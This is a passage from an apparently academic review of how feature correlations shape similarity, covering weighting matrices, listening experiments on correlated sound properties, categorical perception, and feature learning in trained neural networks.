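$W$ is a square table with one row and one column for each feature. It has to be positive semidefinite, which means it never makes a squared distance negative. In a fixed-basis model $W$ is zero off the diagonal, and the formula reduces to $d^2 = \sum_k w_k (x_k - y_k)^2$. Additive clustering has this form when its similarities are converted to distances with $d^2 = s_{ii} + s_{jj} - 2s_{ij}$. The contrast model also has this form when only distinctive features count, they count equally in both directions, and salience is additive, meaning that the salience of a set is the sum of its members' saliences. City-block distance has this form too for yes-or-no features, because their differences are 0 or 1 in size and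 squaring doesn't change either number.

A learned basis allows any positive semidefinite $W$. With two features, the off-diagonal entries add the term $2W_{12}(x_1-y_1)(x_2-y_2)$ to the squared distance, and its sign depends on whether the two differences have the same sign. Any such $W$ can be written as $W = M^\top M$, so using it is equivalent to passing the items through a linear layer $M$ and then measuring Euclidean distance.

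A full $W$ takes more data to fit than a diagonal one. One of the networks Peterson and colleagues used described each picture with 4,096 features, so a diagonal $W$ has 4,096 entries to estimate, while a full one has about 8.4 million. They had ratings for 7,140 pairs of pictures in each image set. They chose the diagonal version to limit the data they needed, and mention earlier work by Gershman and Tenenbaum that used a full matrix.

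### Two features correlated at 0.97

Suppose that height and weight, each scaled to a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.97 in some group of animals. In one pair of these animals, the second is one unit taller and one unit heavier than the first, a difference of (1, 1). In another pair, the second is one unit taller and one unit lighter, a difference of (1, −1), which is very unusual in this group.

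Under a diagonal $W$, both differences have a squared length of $w_1 + w_2$, whatever the two weights are. A full $W$ can make them unequal, and the correlation suggests two opposite ways of doing so. One is to set $W$ equal to the covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.97 \\ 0.97 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which stretches the directions in which the animals already vary most. The squared lengths are then $2 + 2(0.97) = 3.94$ and $2 - 2(0.97) = 0.06$. The other is to set $W$ equal to the inverse of $\Sigma$. Statisticians call this whitening, because it rescales the data until they vary equally in every direction. The squared lengths become $2/1.97$, or about 1.0, and $2/0.03$, or about 67.

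| $W$ | $d^2$ for (1, 1) | $d^2$ for (1, −1) | $e^{-d}$ for (1, 1) | $e^{-d}$ for (1, −1) | weight of joint dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal, $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 98.5% |
| covariance | 3.94 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.78 | over 99.9% |
| inverse covariance | 1.0 | 67 | 0.37 | 0.0003 | 50% |

Suppose taller animals tend to be heavier, and people compare a tall, light animal with a short, heavy one. If they weight differences by covariance, the two should look almost the same. If they whiten, the two should look extremely different, because the difference between them runs against the correlation. Under a diagonal model, the correlation doesn't affect the comparison.

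Height and weight increase together along the joint dimension in the last column. This dimension already accounts for 98.5% of the squared distance when both features count equally, so its share can't distinguish equal weighting from covariance weighting very well. Comparing (1, 1) with (1, −1) can distinguish them, and a later section describes listening experiments that make this comparison.

Changing the generalization curve doesn't help a diagonal model, because any curve that falls with distance gives equal distances the same similarity. Switching to city-block distance doesn't help either, because it depends only on the size of the difference on each dimension, not its sign.

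The contrast model can still accommodate correlated features, because Tversky's theorem doesn't require salience to be additive. Suppose one animal has both wings and feathers, and another has neither. Their distinctive features have a total salience of $f(\{\text{wings}, \text{feathers}\})$. If instead one animal has only wings and the other only feathers, the total is $f(\{\text{wings}\}) + f(\{\text{feathers}\})$. Without additivity, the two totals can differ. But $f$ then needs a value for every combination of features, and the model doesn't determine those values.

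### Counting the same contrast more than once

A diagonal model that weights all features equally also counts the information shared by correlated features more than once. In the table of animals and plants, canary and oak have a squared distance of 4, and half of this comes from "moves" and "roots", although the two columns contain the same information. With only one of these columns, the squared distance would be 3. If the table had ten properties that separate all the animals from all the plants, it would be 12. The squared distance between canary and salmon would be 2 in every case.

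With equal weights, $k$ copies of a feature count $k$ times. Setting $W$ to the covariance matrix makes the problem worse, since the copies then count $k^2$ times. Whitening counts them once. (Exact copies make the covariance matrix non-invertible, so this calculation inverts it only along directions in which the items vary.) In the hidden layer of the linear network, the copies count $\sqrt{k}$ times, which is between whitening and equal weighting.

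An equal-weight model would place birds far from fish if its list contained wings, feathers and beaks, because it would count each of these correlated features separately. This can look like the acquired salience that Rogers and McClelland found, but it depends on which features the modeller listed, and it doesn't change the importance of wings by themselves. A diagonal model would need a larger weight for wings, and some reason for assigning it, to group a new bird with others that share only its wings, as Rogers and McClelland's network did.

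Additive clustering avoids the duplication because it defines a property by the items that have it. Wings, feathers and beaks become one cluster if exactly the same animals have them. But similarity judgments determine that cluster's weight, so the model doesn't predict how the weight should grow as more properties are added.

### Can attention remove the redundancy?

Defenders of fixed dimensions can reply that people don't have to weight every feature equally. If $k$ features are copies of each other, attention could give each a weight of $1/k$, and together they would count as one feature.

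Giving correlated features less weight works when the features agree but fails when they disagree. If height and body weight each get a coefficient of ½, the squared lengths of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both fall to 1. Whitening gives about 1 for the first but 67 for the second. The discount therefore makes a mismatch between the two features less noticeable, even though a mismatch would be surprising.

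ALCOVE's learning rule wouldn't produce the discount by itself either. Two identical dimensions have identical effects on the error, so gradient descent changes their attention strengths by the same amount. For a given error signal, their combined attention changes twice as fast as a single dimension's. The generalized context model limits total attention, but if three copies and one unrelated dimension all have equal weights, the copies still receive 75% of it.

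A better reply is that people may learn a correlation without changing the distances between items. Medin and colleagues (1982) trained people on descriptions of patients with a disease in which certain symptoms were correlated. When asked which of two new patients was more likely to have the disease, people tended to choose the one whose symptoms preserved the correlation, even if that patient had fewer of the typical symptoms.

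A model that stores examples can do something similar with a diagonal $W$. Suppose it stores one patient with two symptoms and one with neither, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. A new patient with both symptoms has a total similarity of $1 + 0.04 = 1.04$ to the stored patients, while a new patient with only one symptom has a total of $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. One perfect match is worth more than two partial ones because the exponential function turns a sum of differences into a product of similarities. The correlation is in the stored examples, which don't change the distance between any two patients. Rejecting a fixed basis therefore requires evidence about which pairs look alike, not just evidence that people use correlations when they classify things.

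### Where the axes come from

A modeller need not use height and weight as the axes. Multidimensional scaling might recover "size" and "build" instead, and with those axes a diagonal $W$ can give any of the results in the table above. Weights of 1.97 for size and 0.03 for build reproduce 3.94 and 0.06, and weights of about 0.51 and 33 reproduce the whitened values. Suitable axes always exist, because every positive semidefinite matrix is diagonal in some set of perpendicular axes.

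The mathematics is correct, but the reply makes a fixed basis very hard to test unless the axes must stay in place once chosen. Nosofsky's four category tasks are useful evidence because the same set of positions had to fit all of them. Even then, the dimensions come from the similarity data, and the model doesn't explain how people came to have them. *On the similarity of features* makes a related criticism of Tversky, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity, so a theory of similarity can't take features as given.

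Experiments provide good evidence that people keep to particular axes for some kinds of stimuli. Psychologists call two dimensions separable if people can easily attend to one and ignore the other, as with shape and colour, and integral if the two tend to merge into one overall impression, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour.

*Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization* (Kruschke, 1991) reports an experiment with rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a vertical line inside them. The eight stimuli formed an octagon in the space of these two dimensions. Four groups of 40 people each learned a different way of dividing the octagon in half. Two of the divisions depended on only one dimension, and the other two cut across the octagon diagonally. People learned the single-dimension categories much faster.

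ALCOVE reproduced this difference with four adjustable parameters. A standard network with eight hidden units, trained by backpropagation, did not, even though Kruschke gave it five. It learned all the categories at about the same pace because its hidden units can respond to a diagonal direction as easily as to height or position. The freedom to learn a basis made the network a worse model of people in this experiment. But height and position were uncorrelated across the eight stimuli, so the network had no correlation from which to learn a preferred direction. The experiment shows that people start out with a preference for certain axes, but not whether long exposure to correlated dimensions would change those axes.

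Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, found a different pattern for colours. They used a classic set of category problems with eight stimuli that vary in three dimensions, each with two values. In the Type II problem, two dimensions matter in combination and the third is irrelevant. For example, black squares and white triangles belong to one category, and white squares and black triangles to the other, regardless of size. In Types III, IV and V, all three dimensions matter to some extent. With separable dimensions, people learn Type II faster than these three, presumably because they can ignore the irrelevant dimension.

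When the dimensions were hue, brightness and saturation, the order reversed, and people made significantly fewer errors on Types III and IV than on Type II. The difference between Types V and II was too small to be conclusive. ALCOVE fitted the results best when its attention learning rate was zero. Nosofsky and Palmeri warn that people learned every problem more slowly than in the earlier experiments with separable dimensions, so the stimuli may have differed in other ways.

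The distinction also applies to hearing. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* reports that people sorted sounds by pitch more slowly when loudness varied, and by loudness more slowly when pitch varied. Euclidean distance also described their similarity judgments better than city-block distance. Rotating the axes changes city-block distance but not Euclidean distance with equal weights. The given axes therefore seem to be psychologically real for separable dimensions, but for integral dimensions they may be little more than a convenient way to write down positions. In *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*, Jones and Goldstone even question whether it is meaningful to call two integral dimensions perpendicular.

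## Does exposure to correlated features change what people hear and see as similar?

When two properties of a sound nearly always change together, listeners quickly become worse at hearing differences that break the pattern. Stilp, Rogers and Kluender (2010) played people sounds with two properties correlated at 0.97, then tested whether they could tell apart sounds that differed against the correlation, much as a tall, light animal differs from a short, heavy one. People did badly at first but recovered with more listening.

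### Sounds on a diagonal

The sounds were artificial mixtures of a French horn and a tenor saxophone, each half a second long, that varied in two properties. Spectral shape was the proportion of each instrument in the mixture. Attack/decay was the time the sound took to reach full loudness before it began to fade, from 20 to 390 milliseconds. The researchers made 18 steps of each property and adjusted them in tests with hundreds of people until any two sounds three steps apart were about equally easy to distinguish. Listeners would have been right 50% of the time by guessing. They were right about 65% of the time when two sounds differed by three steps in one property, and about 69% when they differed by three steps in both.

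Crossing the two properties gives a grid of 324 sounds. The researchers produced the strong correlation by using all 18 sounds on one diagonal, which might run from abrupt and horn-like to gradual and saxophone-like, but only two from the other. Half the listeners heard the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees. The pair that went against the correlation for one group fitted it for the other, so the results can't be due to that pair being harder to hear.

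In one experiment, people drew on Etch-a-Sketches while the sounds played in the background for just over seven minutes. Afterwards, they could easily pick the odd sound out of three if it differed from the others along the correlation, but not if it differed against it, according to *Banking on predictability, the mind increases efficiency* (Barncard, 2010), a news article from the researchers' university.

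In another experiment, people made judgments from the start and received no feedback. On each trial they heard three sounds and decided whether the middle one matched the first or the last. They did well throughout on pairs that followed the correlation. At first they did worse on the pair that went against it and on pairs that differed in only one property, but this difference was gone by the last of three blocks of trials. When the correlation was 0.54 instead of 0.97, the difference did not appear at any stage.

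Stilp and Kluender (2012), in *Efficient Coding and Statistically Optimal Weighting of Covariance among Acoustic Attributes*, repeated the experiment with 40 new listeners, without the single-property pairs. In the first block, listeners were right 67% of the time along the correlation and 60% across it. By the third block the figures were 69% and 65%, and the difference was no longer significant. The initial loss of sensitivity was real but modest. In the paper's model, errors fall exponentially with perceived distance. If the error rate at zero distance is 50%, the rate for guessing, the first-block figures imply that the distance across the correlation had shrunk to a little over half the distance along it.

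As with height and weight, a model that only reweights the two properties can't produce this result, but a model whose fixed axes already ran along the diagonals of the grid could. When two properties vary equally, their principal components always lie on those diagonals, so the experiment doesn't show whether listeners formed a new axis or reweighted one they already had. Giving the properties unequal variances would be a harder test because it would turn the principal component to some other angle.

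### Three networks and a recovery

Stilp, Rogers and Kluender compared their listeners with three small networks that learned from the sounds without labels or target outputs. They used the distance between a network's outputs for two sounds as a proxy for how easily a listener could distinguish them.

The first network was Hebbian, meaning that the connection between two units grows in proportion to the correlation between their activity. It stretches the correlated direction, somewhat like weighting by covariance, and permanently loses the other direction. It predicted the early difficulty but no recovery. The second was anti-Hebbian, meaning that its output units inhibit each other in proportion to their correlation until they are uncorrelated, which is close to whitening. It predicted that differences across the correlation would become easier to hear than differences along it, but listeners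 showed the opposite.

The third network carries out principal component analysis step by step, using a rule from Terence Sanger. Its first output learns in the Hebbian way. The network then subtracts that output's activity from the inputs, so the second output can learn only what remains. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the rows of connections to the two outputs, $Q$ is the correlation matrix of the inputs and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the changes are

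$$\Delta c_1 = \eta\left[c_1Q - (c_1Qc_1^\top)\,c_1\right],$$

$$\Delta c_2 = \eta\left[c_2Q - (c_2Qc_1^\top)\,c_1 - (c_2Qc_2^\top)\,c_2\right].$$

The first term in each bracket is Hebbian growth, and the last term stops the connections from growing without limit. The middle term in the second line removes whatever the first output already represents.

The network starts by copying its inputs, so at first all distances are correct. The first output soon turns toward the correlated direction, and differences across the correlation shrink because neither output represents them well. They grow back as the second output learns. Once the first output has settled and the second no longer overlaps with it, the squared strength $p$ with which the second carries the remaining direction follows

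$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\lambda_2\,p\,(1-p),$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. This is the same logistic growth as in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, except that the variance sets only the speed of learning and not the final strength, so every direction ends at a strength of 1. The finished network has merely rotated its inputs, and all the distances are back where they began.

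This network was the only one of the three to reproduce both the early loss and the recovery. The result fits the idea that people learn the shared dimension first, but gives no reason to think they keep weighting it more heavily. The comparison is narrow, with two input units, two outputs and only three candidate rules. Stilp and Kluender call the network oversimplified, since a brain would almost certainly spread each acoustic property over many neurons.

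### Why the strength of the correlation isn't enough

The set of sounds with a correlation of 0.54 had fewer sounds along the correlation than the set with a correlation of 0.97, more sounds across it, and more trials with those sounds. Stilp and Kluender separated these differences in five experiments with 40 listeners each. The accuracies below come from the first block, and the variance is in squared grid steps.

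| Set of sounds | Correlation | Variance across the correlation | Accuracy along | Accuracy across | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 sounds along, 2 across | 0.98 | 0.47 | 67% | 60% | 0.44 |
| only 8 sounds along | 0.81 | 1.00 | 66% | 60% | 0.43 |
| pair across played 3 times as often | 0.95 | 1.17 | 63% | 59% | 0.37 |
| pair across played 10 times as often | 0.83 | 2.43 | 63% | 60% | 0.36 |
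| 2 more distant sounds added across | 0.83 | 4.29 | 63% | 61% | 0.12 |

Shortening the diagonal to eight sounds reduced the correlation to 0.81 but left the effect almost as large as before. Adding two distant sounds across the diagonal reduced the correlation to about the same level, 0.83, but the effect disappeared. The correlation therefore doesn't predict the effect. The share of the squared distance that lies across the diagonal doesn't predict it either. When the two properties vary equally and have a correlation of $r$, this share is $(1-r)/2$, so it is 8.5% in both of the sets with a correlation of 0.83. The absolute variance across the diagonal did predict the size of the effect. The effect was smaller when this variance was larger, with a correlation of −0.95 over the five experiments.

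Sanger's rule may explain this, because $\lambda_2$ sets how fast the second output recovers. The original network used the correlation matrix and made identical predictions for the two sets with a correlation of 0.83. Stilp and Kluender switched it to the covariance matrix, which preserves the size of the variation. The new version predicted an early loss for the pair played ten times as often and none for the set with the distant sounds.

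The listeners' results support this distinction less firmly than the figure of −0.95 suggests. Accuracy across the correlation was between 59% and 61% in all five experiments. In the two sets with the same correlation, the gap between the two kinds of pair was three points in one and two in the other, and a direct comparison found no significant difference. The loss for the pair played ten times as often was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A safer conclusion is that the correlation needn't be nearly perfect, since the effect was clear at 0.81.

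### Violations that are easy to hear

The pairs that were hard to tell apart lay close to the main diagonal. In *Stimulus Statistics Change Sounds from Near-Indiscriminable to Hyperdiscriminable*, Stilp and Kluender (2016) moved such a pair outward along the other diagonal, keeping its two sounds three steps apart. At a moderate distance, people did as well on this pair as on pairs along the correlation. At the far corner of the grid, they did better on it from the first block, scoring 70% against 63% for pairs along the correlation.

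Stilp and Kluender then withheld the pair until the third block, so every sound in the first two blocks lay on the main diagonal. The table compares accuracy in the third block, and the figures in brackets show accuracy for pairs along the correlation. The top-left figures come from the 2012 experiment.

| Position of the pair across the correlation | Heard from the start | First heard in the third block |
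|---|---|---|
| next to the main diagonal | 65% (69%) | 63% (66%) |
| far corner | 73% (67%) | 79.5% (69%) |

The 79.5% accuracy is well above the 69% of earlier listeners who had heard sounds with no correlation between the properties. Under the same assumption about errors as before, the perceived distance had almost doubled. The corner pair was new only in how it combined values of attack/decay and spectral shape, none of which was unusual on its own.

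This result is hard to explain with any single weighting of the dimensions, even a learned one. People who first heard the pair in the third block had all heard the same kind of sounds until then, whether their pair lay near the diagonal or in the corner. The difference between the two sounds was also the same in size and direction for both pairs. Under a single weighting, distance depends only on that difference, so any weighting learned in the first two blocks would make both pairs equally easy. Either the weighting changed very quickly once people heard the new sounds, or it depends on where in the space the sounds lie, as it did for the objects with roots or skin in Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear network.

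Principal components couldn't account for the result either. In the experiments that presented all the sounds equally often, the variance across the correlation predicted performance well (r = −0.87). But the prediction error for the late corner pair was more than six times the next largest. Stilp and Kluender attribute the extra sensitivity to rarity, and point to neurons' stronger responses to unexpected sounds.

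These sessions lasted at most about 40 minutes, and longer experience may have a different outcome. Stilp and Kluender cite two visual cues to a surface's slant, the difference between the two eyes' images and the change in the surface's texture. After a lifetime in which these cues agree, people perceive them as a single dimension of slant. The principal-components network would eventually recover the difference between the cues even if they disagreed only rarely. So either natural disagreements are too small or too rare to learn from, or long experience merges dimensions in a way that the network doesn't capture.

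### The same exposure in ferrets

The listening experiments can't show where the change occurs, because people might hear the same difference but make less use of it. In *Adaptive Efficient Coding of Correlated Acoustic Properties*, Lu, Liu and colleagues looked for the change in 65 neurons in the primary auditory cortex of two awake ferrets. The sounds varied in how fast their loudness fluctuated and in the frequency at which their spectrum peaked. The ferrets heard 33 test sounds from across the grid formed by these two properties, then 19 minutes of sounds from one diagonal, along which the properties were correlated, and then the test sounds again. A shorter round of exposure and testing followed.

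For each neuron, the researchers compared how much its response differed between sounds with how much it varied when the same sound was repeated. This signal-to-noise ratio stayed the same along the correlation and fell across it. It didn't change significantly for either acoustic property on its own, so changes in the neurons' sensitivity to each property separately wouldn't explain the result. The ratio fell because responses to different sounds had become more alike, while the noise had not changed. The fall was largest near the diagonal that the animals had heard and smaller toward the corners, which is broadly consistent with the human results. The overall fall was only just significant (p = 0.04).

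A decoder that Lu and colleagues trained to identify sounds from the neurons' activity also became worse at distinguishing sounds across the correlation. Meanwhile, neurons tuned to the two properties became less correlated with each other. An anti-Hebbian network would also reduce these correlations, but it would improve sensitivity across the correlation. Cortex seems to combine features of the different networks. Behaviour that matches principal component analysis doesn't show that neurons implement Sanger's rule.

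Stilp and Kluender found in 2011 that listeners still adapted to two correlated properties of sounds when a third varied independently. Lu and colleagues found the same in a further experiment with ferrets, using fundamental frequency, which largely determines pitch, as the third property. These results matter because natural sounds rarely vary in only two ways.

### Learned categories in vision

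Unlike these listeners, people who learn to sort pictures into categories get information about which differences are important, and their sense of similarity often changes as a result. Members of different categories come to look more different (separation), and members of the same category come to look more alike (compression). Psychologists call this learned categorical perception.

Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, explain it as a reduction in the number of dimensions. If $k$ of the pictures' $N$ features covary with category membership, learners detect those $k$ and ignore the others, so the space in which they judge similarity shrinks from $N$ dimensions to $k$.

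In one experiment, people learned to sort line drawings of fish into "Kailfish" and "Limfish". The tail, upper fin, side fin and mouth each came in two forms, and between one and four of these features, depending on the group, matched the category perfectly. Two other features, the shape and position of some dots, were always irrelevant. People rated the dissimilarity of the same 80 pairs of fish from 1 to 9 before and after 200 training trials with feedback.

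About 40% of the participants learned the categories. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.5 points for fish from different categories and fell by 1.2 points for fish from the same category. Among those who didn't learn the categories, ratings rose by about 0.45 points for fish from different categories and stayed the same for fish from the same category. Most of the change came from successful learning, not just from seeing the fish.

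Ignoring features can explain the compression but not the separation, because removing a dimension never increases a distance. For fish from different categories to be rated as more different than before, either the remaining features must count for more or people must spread their ratings more widely, and the instructions did encourage them to use the whole scale.

The fish also allow a comparison between a feature's correlation with the category and its correlation with other features. In every group, each feature that matched the category did so perfectly. In the group with four such features, those features also correlated perfectly with each other, while the group with only one had no other feature that correlated perfectly with it. If features gained weight from varying together, as well as from predicting the label, the effects should have been larger with four. Pérez-Gay and colleagues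 found no significant difference in separation, compression or speed of learning, as in their earlier work with textures. This may be because any single matching feature was enough to sort the fish, so people could pick the most obvious one and ignore the rest. They would then have reduced the space to one dimension rather than $k$, and a fixed-basis model with adjustable attention could describe the change.

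But this comparison included only about 35 learners, divided among four groups. The number of matching features accounted for around 10% of the relevant variation in both separation and compression, so a larger study might well find a difference.

Brain recordings leave some doubt about whether the fish looked different to people or people only judged them differently. Learners had a larger electrical response over the back of the head 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared, which is early enough to suggest a change in perception. People with a larger increase tended to show more separation and compression. But a later response, at 400 to 600 milliseconds, predicted the change in ratings better, and researchers usually associate responses that late with decisions.

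Four participants also seemed to learn without labels. They sorted more than 80% of the fish correctly from the start of training, apparently because they had noticed the groups while rating pairs. Pérez-Gay and colleagues found a similar effect in an artificial network that learned first to reproduce the pictures and then to categorize them. Slight separation and compression appeared in the first stage, and both increased sharply as soon as training with labels began. The researchers trained the network only on fish with four matching features and deliberately overfitted it to a small set of pictures. Training it on fish with fewer matching features would help show how much of the early change came from the correlations among features.

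## What besides correlation decides how strongly a trained network represents a feature?

In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, features that vary together gain weight predictably. Weighting is less predictable in nonlinear networks, where it also depends heavily on how hard a feature is to compute, how often it occurs and how large the connections are before training. These factors can outweigh or even cancel the effect of correlation.

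### Features that compete to predict one label

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, controlling how often, say, a triangle was red. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name an image's shape, texture or colour. They then tested which of these properties probes could read from the upper layers of the trained networks and of untrained networks with random weights.

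Even before training, probes could decode colour, shape and texture at rates above chance. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. When only one of these properties was related to the label, training made that property easier to decode and the other two harder, though still above chance.

In another version of the images, shape and colour were perfectly correlated, so either was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to decode than before training. The same happened to texture when it always matched shape.

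This result looks like the reverse of what Rogers and McClelland found because the networks had different tasks. Rogers and McClelland's network had to predict wings, feathers and flight as separate outputs, whose error signals reinforced one another. The image networks had only one label to predict, so once colour predicted it, no error was left to strengthen shape. Correlated features help each other when a network has to output them all, but they can compete when it only has to use them to predict something else.

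A linear example shows how training can amplify a difference in signal size. Suppose a colour signal is three times as large as a shape signal, and the two always agree. If the connections start at zero, gradient descent changes each one in proportion to its signal, so the colour connection becomes three times as strong as the shape connection. Each feature's contribution to the prediction is its signal multiplied by its connection, so colour contributes nine times as much as shape, or 90% of the prediction. If colour is easy to decode before training because its signal is large, this would explain why the order before training predicted the order afterwards.

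Hermann and Lampinen also varied the correlation. One property always determined the label, and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1, which is chance, and 0.9. After training, the second property was generally as easy to decode as in an untrained network or harder, by about the same amount whatever the correlation. It became slightly easier to decode only at 0.9. These are probe results, so they don't rule out a gradual change in how far apart the network places the images.

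Networks can also rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label more reliably. In a further experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks to predict a yes-or-no label from 32 binary inputs. The hard feature was an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and it matched the label 90% of the time. The easy feature could be extracted by a single layer. Once it matched the label 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard feature. The training set had only 256 examples, which probably made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

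### Features that each have their own output

A similar bias appears when every feature has its own output, so competition for a label can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues described earlier, the easy feature dominated the last hidden layer even though the easy and hard features were independent.

The order in which a network learns features partly determines how strongly it represents them. When the network learned the hard feature first and the easy one later, the gap in explained variance narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more. In the original version, learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

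The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and the answer may account for little of the activity that produces it. XOR is a convenient example. With rectified linear units, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0, one network can compute it from the sum of the inputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad \hat{y} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

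Another can compute it from their difference:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad \hat{y} = h_1 + h_2.$$

Both hidden layers serve only to compute XOR, yet over the four possible inputs, the value of XOR explains only 9% of the hidden variance in the sum network and 33% in the difference network. In the sum network's hidden layer, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie further apart than any other pair, even though they have the same XOR value. The remaining variance also comes from the two input bits needed to compute XOR, but a measure based only on the XOR value doesn't count it.

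The hard feature in the experiment was whether the sum of four binary inputs was odd. Because those inputs can form 16 patterns, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the network's representations the whole pattern explained, instead of only whether the sum was odd. By this broader measure, the easy feature still explained much more variance when both features were trained together. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the two features explained about the same amount, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more.

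How often a feature occurs also affects how strongly the network represents it. In a version with two easy and two hard features, one of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rarer features explained less variance, although the network computed all four perfectly. The researchers suggest that common features receive more updates and are learned earlier. But part of the difference would remain even if the network moved its representation by the same distance for each feature. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if it is present half the time and 0.09 if it is present a tenth of the time, so the rarer one would contribute 36% as much.

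One of the smaller experiments comes close to testing correlation directly. The researchers supplied the easy feature through four or eight identical inputs instead of one, which widened the gap between the easy and hard features only slightly. In this network, then, the number of correlated inputs mattered much less than the difficulty of the computation. But copying an input is different from adding correlated outputs, which form stronger modes in the theory of Saxe and colleagues.

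Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had similar biases and some of their own. Features generally explained more variance if the transformer output them earlier in a sequence or if they had more possible values. For example, near the output, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because each possible answer has its own output unit.

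The bias toward easy features has exceptions. When networks classified the colour, texture and shape of a single object, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape accounted for the most in ResNets, even though they had learned colour first. Adding two irrelevant objects to the image and reducing each property to a yes-or-no question reversed the order in ResNets. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removed or reversed the bias in small networks under some optimizers, including Adam, but only at the very end of training. Lampinen and colleagues did not find this reversal in their transformers.

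Unequal variance matters in practice to anyone who simplifies a representation before studying it. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still answered correctly on the easy feature, but its answers on the hard feature were no better than chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature appeared one component lower for each easy feature added.

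### Features unrelated to the label

Features can also gain weight without being correlated with anything. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) analyses a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units that sorts items into two classes. Every item contains core features, which depend on its class, and background features, which are independent of the class and of each other. All the features point in perpendicular directions in the input, so a network could ignore the background features and still classify every item correctly.

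It doesn't, because of how its units switch on. Early in training, many units become active for nearly all items of one class and almost none of the other. If $z_j$ is the amount of background feature $j$ in an item, the average change in such a unit's connection to that feature is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{own class}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{other class}})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\,z_j\right],$$

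where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network is sorting pictures of cats and dogs, and the brightness of the background averages 0.5 for both. A linear unit is always active, so the cats contribute 0.25, the dogs contribute −0.25, and the total is zero. A unit that is active only for cats gets the 0.25 without the −0.25. Its connection to brightness therefore grows even though brightness says nothing about the animal.

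Zhang and colleagues prove that the connections to background features, added together, reach roughly the same order of magnitude as those to core features. In the linear version of the network, they stay close to zero. Neither correlation between features nor correlation with the label can account for this result, so there is a clear limit to what the linear theory can explain about nonlinear networks. The formula suggests that the background features need a positive average, which they have in this model. If $z_j$ averaged zero, a unit active for every item of its class would gain nothing on average.

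Background features gained in this way don't get their own dimension. The same unit responds to both kinds of feature, so a brighter background affects it in the same way as a more typical cat. Making the background features negative in new items reduced the units' activity, and the network's errors on those items remained high although its training error was close to zero.

The theorem gives orders of magnitude, not shares of variance, and assumes that the connections to the output never change. The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. After the researchers added a red border, unrelated to the labels, to a standard set of photographs, pictures of what the network's units responded to differed visibly in colour.

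This result is in some tension with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training makes irrelevant features harder to decode, but the two results have different baselines. Random connections already pass on a good deal of information about colour and shape, and training can reduce the total while still adding some irrelevant information. Both papers found that irrelevant features remain in the trained representation.

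### Lazy and rich training

A network's starting connections determine whether training changes its hidden layers much at all. If they are large enough, every connection needs to change by only a tiny fraction of its value to fit the data. The output for an input $x$ then stays close to a linear approximation,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0),$$

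where $\theta$ stands for all the connections and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. The slopes $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ depend only on the starting connections. They act as a fixed list of features for each input, and training merely decides how much each entry counts toward the output.

The same prediction can be written as a comparison with the training examples $x_i$:

$$f(x) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_i c_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

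The kernel $K$ is a fixed measure of the similarity between two inputs, and training sets only the coefficients $c_i$. Researchers call this lazy training. It resembles Nosofsky's generalized context model, but that model can shift its attention between dimensions, which a lazy network can't do in its hidden layers.

Lazy training therefore removes the effect of feature correlation on hidden distances. If the four-item network started with large random connections and a wide hidden layer, the canary, salmon, oak and rose would begin about equally far apart and stay that way while the network learned to output their properties. With small starting connections, as in the earlier calculation, training instead leaves the canary further from the oak than from the salmon. This kind of training, which changes the hidden representation, is called rich.

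Most practical networks lie somewhere between these extremes. Lampinen and colleagues measured a somewhat larger bias toward easy features when the connections started smaller, as expected if the bias comes from rich learning. A single network can also move from one regime toward the other. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish 500 pictures of aeroplanes from 53 of trucks. A small star in the corner of each picture was white or black depending on the class. Before it had learned to single out the star, the network classified almost all the training pictures correctly, but only about 80% of new ones. As training continued, the pixels of the star gained weight, and accuracy on new pictures rose to 99.38%.

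### Measuring the learned metric

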